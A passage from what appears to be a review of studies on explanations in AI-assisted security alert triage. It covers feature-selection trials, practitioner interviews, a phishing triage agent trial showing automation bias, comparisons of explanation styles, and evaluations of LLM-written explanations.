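| Seconds per alert | 187 | 142 | 183 |
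| Reported confidence | 79.9% | 84.6% | 79.6% |
| Reported trust in explanations | 5.23 | 4.95 | 4.94 |

Participants got 45 of 52 answers right with the features ContextBuddy selected and 34 with all the features, an increase of 21.1 percentage points. They also took 24% less time. Seven of the 11 extra correct answers were for alerts on benign traffic that a classifier had mistaken for an attack. Nobody classified these alerts correctly with all the features, but about half did with the selection.

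The trial is evidence for showing people less information, but it doesn't test whether explanations help, because participants saw SHAP attributions in every condition, including the one without ContextBuddy's selection. Participants trusted those explanations slightly less when they performed best, so a trust questionnaire alone would have misrepresented the assistant. The performance gain disappeared when participants could switch back to the full set of features. Singh and colleagues always put this condition last, so tiredness may have contributed, but participants also reported that the two views sometimes conflicted. Experienced analysts might handle such conflicts better.

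### What practitioners expect from explanations

Mink, Benkraouda and colleagues interviewed 18 security practitioners about four kinds of explanation for *Everybody's Got ML, Tell Me What Else You Have* (2023). Sixteen expected similar past examples to help, and 16 expected the flagged object's history to help. The count was 15 for highlighted features and 14 for a confidence value. These are opinions about examples that the interviewers described, and the study didn't measure anyone's decisions.

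Ten of the practitioners wanted to use explanations to check whether the model was right, and nine wanted to use them to understand the security event. Nobody mentioned confidence values as a way to understand events, although one participant would have used them to set a policy, such as manually investigating anything below 70%. Mink and colleagues argue that most research on explanations helps people check the model, while analysts also need context that helps them act. One participant wanted to know which addresses and ports to block at the current stage of the kill chain.

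Some participants worried that a wrong explanation could lead an analyst to dismiss a real attack. Others expected explanations to add to their work, because they would investigate an alert anyway. Most still considered a tool's inaccuracy, especially its false positives, a key obstacle to adoption. Explanations wouldn't remove false positives, though they might make each one quicker to dismiss.

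By 2026, concern had shifted towards over-reliance on language models. Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, interviewed 25 practitioners from 17 organisations, all of whom had used such models. In almost all the interviews, over-reliance received the highest rating of the five risks discussed. A few participants admitted that they didn't always check a model's output. One manager said that reviews seem unnecessary while the model works well, so people skip one, then another, until they have handed decisions over to the model without noticing.

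Many of these practitioners wanted reasons and sources to verify an answer. Others doubted that this would help, because a language model can give plausible reasons for a wrong conclusion and its citations can be unreliable. In one organisation, a model kept flagging the nightly backups as possible data theft, and its reasons would have sounded sensible to anyone unfamiliar with the backup schedule.

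### A trial with 167 professional analysts

*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) measured over-reliance directly. The trial tested a Microsoft AI agent that judges whether emails reported by users are malicious, and Bono works for Microsoft. The trial used emails rather than network traffic, but the analyst's task is similar. In both cases, analysts work through a long queue with few real attacks, and software gives them a verdict.

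Each of the 167 analysts classified 25 emails. A control group of 52 saw them in random order without the agent. A second group of 56 saw the agent's verdicts, with short written rationales available, and the emails it considered malicious were placed first. A third group of 59 saw the emails in the same order as the second but didn't know about the agent. The agent had made no mistakes on the original emails, so Bono introduced errors by reversing some verdicts and substituting plausible rationales from similar emails. The second group knew that about 80% of "malicious" verdicts and 95% of "not malicious" verdicts were correct.

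The table shows how often analysts' classifications matched the agent's. The control group never saw its verdicts, so the first column of percentages is a baseline:

| Agent's verdict | Match in control group | Match among analysts who saw the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| "Malicious", correct | 82% | 88% |
| "Malicious", wrong | 48% | 54% |
| "Not malicious", correct | 65% | 86% |
| "Not malicious", wrong | 17% | 46% |

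Analysts who saw the agent's verdicts missed 46% of the attacks it had wrongly cleared, compared with 17% in the control group. They didn't follow its "malicious" verdicts significantly more often than would be expected from the control group's judgements. Bono's conclusion that analysts did not rubber-stamp those verdicts is therefore fair, but missing an attack that the agent wrongly cleared is the more dangerous error.

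Some of the increase may come from the order of the emails. The second group always saw the wrongly cleared attack among the last 20 emails, the other 19 of which were harmless, and analysts may have relaxed by then. The third group saw the same order without verdicts, so comparing it with the second would separate the effect of the order from that of the verdicts, but the published table compares only the second group with the control group. The trial also does not separate the effect of the rationale from that of the verdict, because analysts who saw one could also see the other.

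Following the agent also helped the second group correctly clear about four more harmless emails per 25-email queue, but they missed about 0.3 more attacks. Ignoring the smaller differences for "malicious" verdicts, this trade-off is worthwhile only if a missed attack does less harm than about 14 false alarms. Many organisations would consider a successful phishing attack far more harmful than that.

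Bono concludes instead that analysts should not review the emails the agent clears, since they tend to agree with it anyway. Under this rule, analysts found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute on the original sample. About 83% of this gain came from skipping the cleared emails, and 17% from seeing the agent's verdicts and rationales. Bono also reports that F1 rose from 0.53 to 0.93. But the agent alone decides the cleared emails, and it had made no errors on that sample, so much of the rise reflects its accuracy rather than better decisions by analysts. With an agent with 80% precision and recall, F1 was 0.77, and recall did not improve.

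The pattern in the last row is an example of automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as relying too much on automated outputs while discounting contradictory information. Explanations can reduce or worsen this bias. According to research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), they reduce over-reliance when checking the output is easy compared with solving the task alone. Asking people to decide before they see the recommendation also reduces it. PROVEX's explanations may be easy to check, because an analyst can look in the logs to see whether the web server really started a shell. A rationale for clearing an email is harder to check if it describes the absence of anything suspicious.

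### Which style of explanation works best

Rajhans (2026), in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, compared four styles of explanation for an AI assistant's recommendations. Twelve security analysts and 12 graduate students each judged 16 simulated alerts, four with each style. The written rationales came from a GPT-based system and had two or three sentences. The counterfactuals described what would change the recommendation, for example if the source address were not on a list of known threats:

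| Style | Correct decisions | Seconds per alert | Reported workload (0–100) | Reported trust (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence bars | 65% | 18.4 | 37.5 | 54.2 |
| Written rationale | 71% | 16.7 | 42.1 | 62.7 |
| Counterfactual | 78% | 21.2 | 58.3 | 71.4 |
| Confidence bars with optional rationale | 82% | 19.1 | 49.6 | 77.9 |

The combined style did best, although its accuracy lead over counterfactuals was not statistically significant. Written rationales were the fastest to use, but Rajhans reports that novices sometimes accepted them uncritically. The size of this effect is unknown because the paper doesn't give separate accuracy figures for novices and professionals, or for correct and incorrect recommendations.

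Every participant saw an explanation for every alert, so the trial can rank the four styles but can't show that any of them is better than a recommendation with no explanation. Rajhans calls the last column "trust calibration", but it comes from a questionnaire about how much people trust automation. A score of 77.9 is well calibrated only if the assistant deserves that much trust, and the paper doesn't report how often the assistant's recommendations were right.

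### Explanations written by language models

*Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026) tested whether language models' explanations match what the attacker did. Another language model scored the agreement from 1 to 5. The average score was 4.64 for movement between machines, 4.42 for attempts to keep access, 4.23 for exfiltration and 3.79 for a general classification task. Two of the researchers also rated 30 explanations by hand to check the scoring.

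These scores cover only activity that the models correctly identified as malicious, so they leave out false alarms and missed attacks, where an analyst most needs protection from convincing explanations. They also measure how well an explanation matches the attack rather than whether it reflects the model's calculation.

Readability is even weaker evidence. Ndichu and colleagues describe LogPrompt, which uses a language model to interpret computer logs. Six experts rated the usefulness and readability of its explanations between 4.19 and 4.50 out of 5, but in a separate test its F1 score for detecting anomalies was at most 0.45.

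There is some evidence that AI assistants speed up security work. In a Microsoft trial of its Security Copilot assistant with 149 novices, those who used it were 25.9% faster and 7% more accurate. The assistant also summarised incidents and answered questions, so the trial doesn't isolate the effect of its explanations. Ndichu and colleagues also caution that Microsoft was evaluating its own product without blinding. They also list HuntGPT, which combines an anomaly detector, feature attributions and a language model. It reportedly cut investigation time by 37% in a small study.

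Records from one working SOC suggest that analysts may want a different kind of help. Over ten months, 45 analysts sent 3,090 queries to GPT-4, and the largest group, 31%, was about understanding or writing commands. According to *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), the analysts mainly used the model to interpret technical data and improve their writing, and made the decisions themselves. The records don't show whether those decisions became more accurate.
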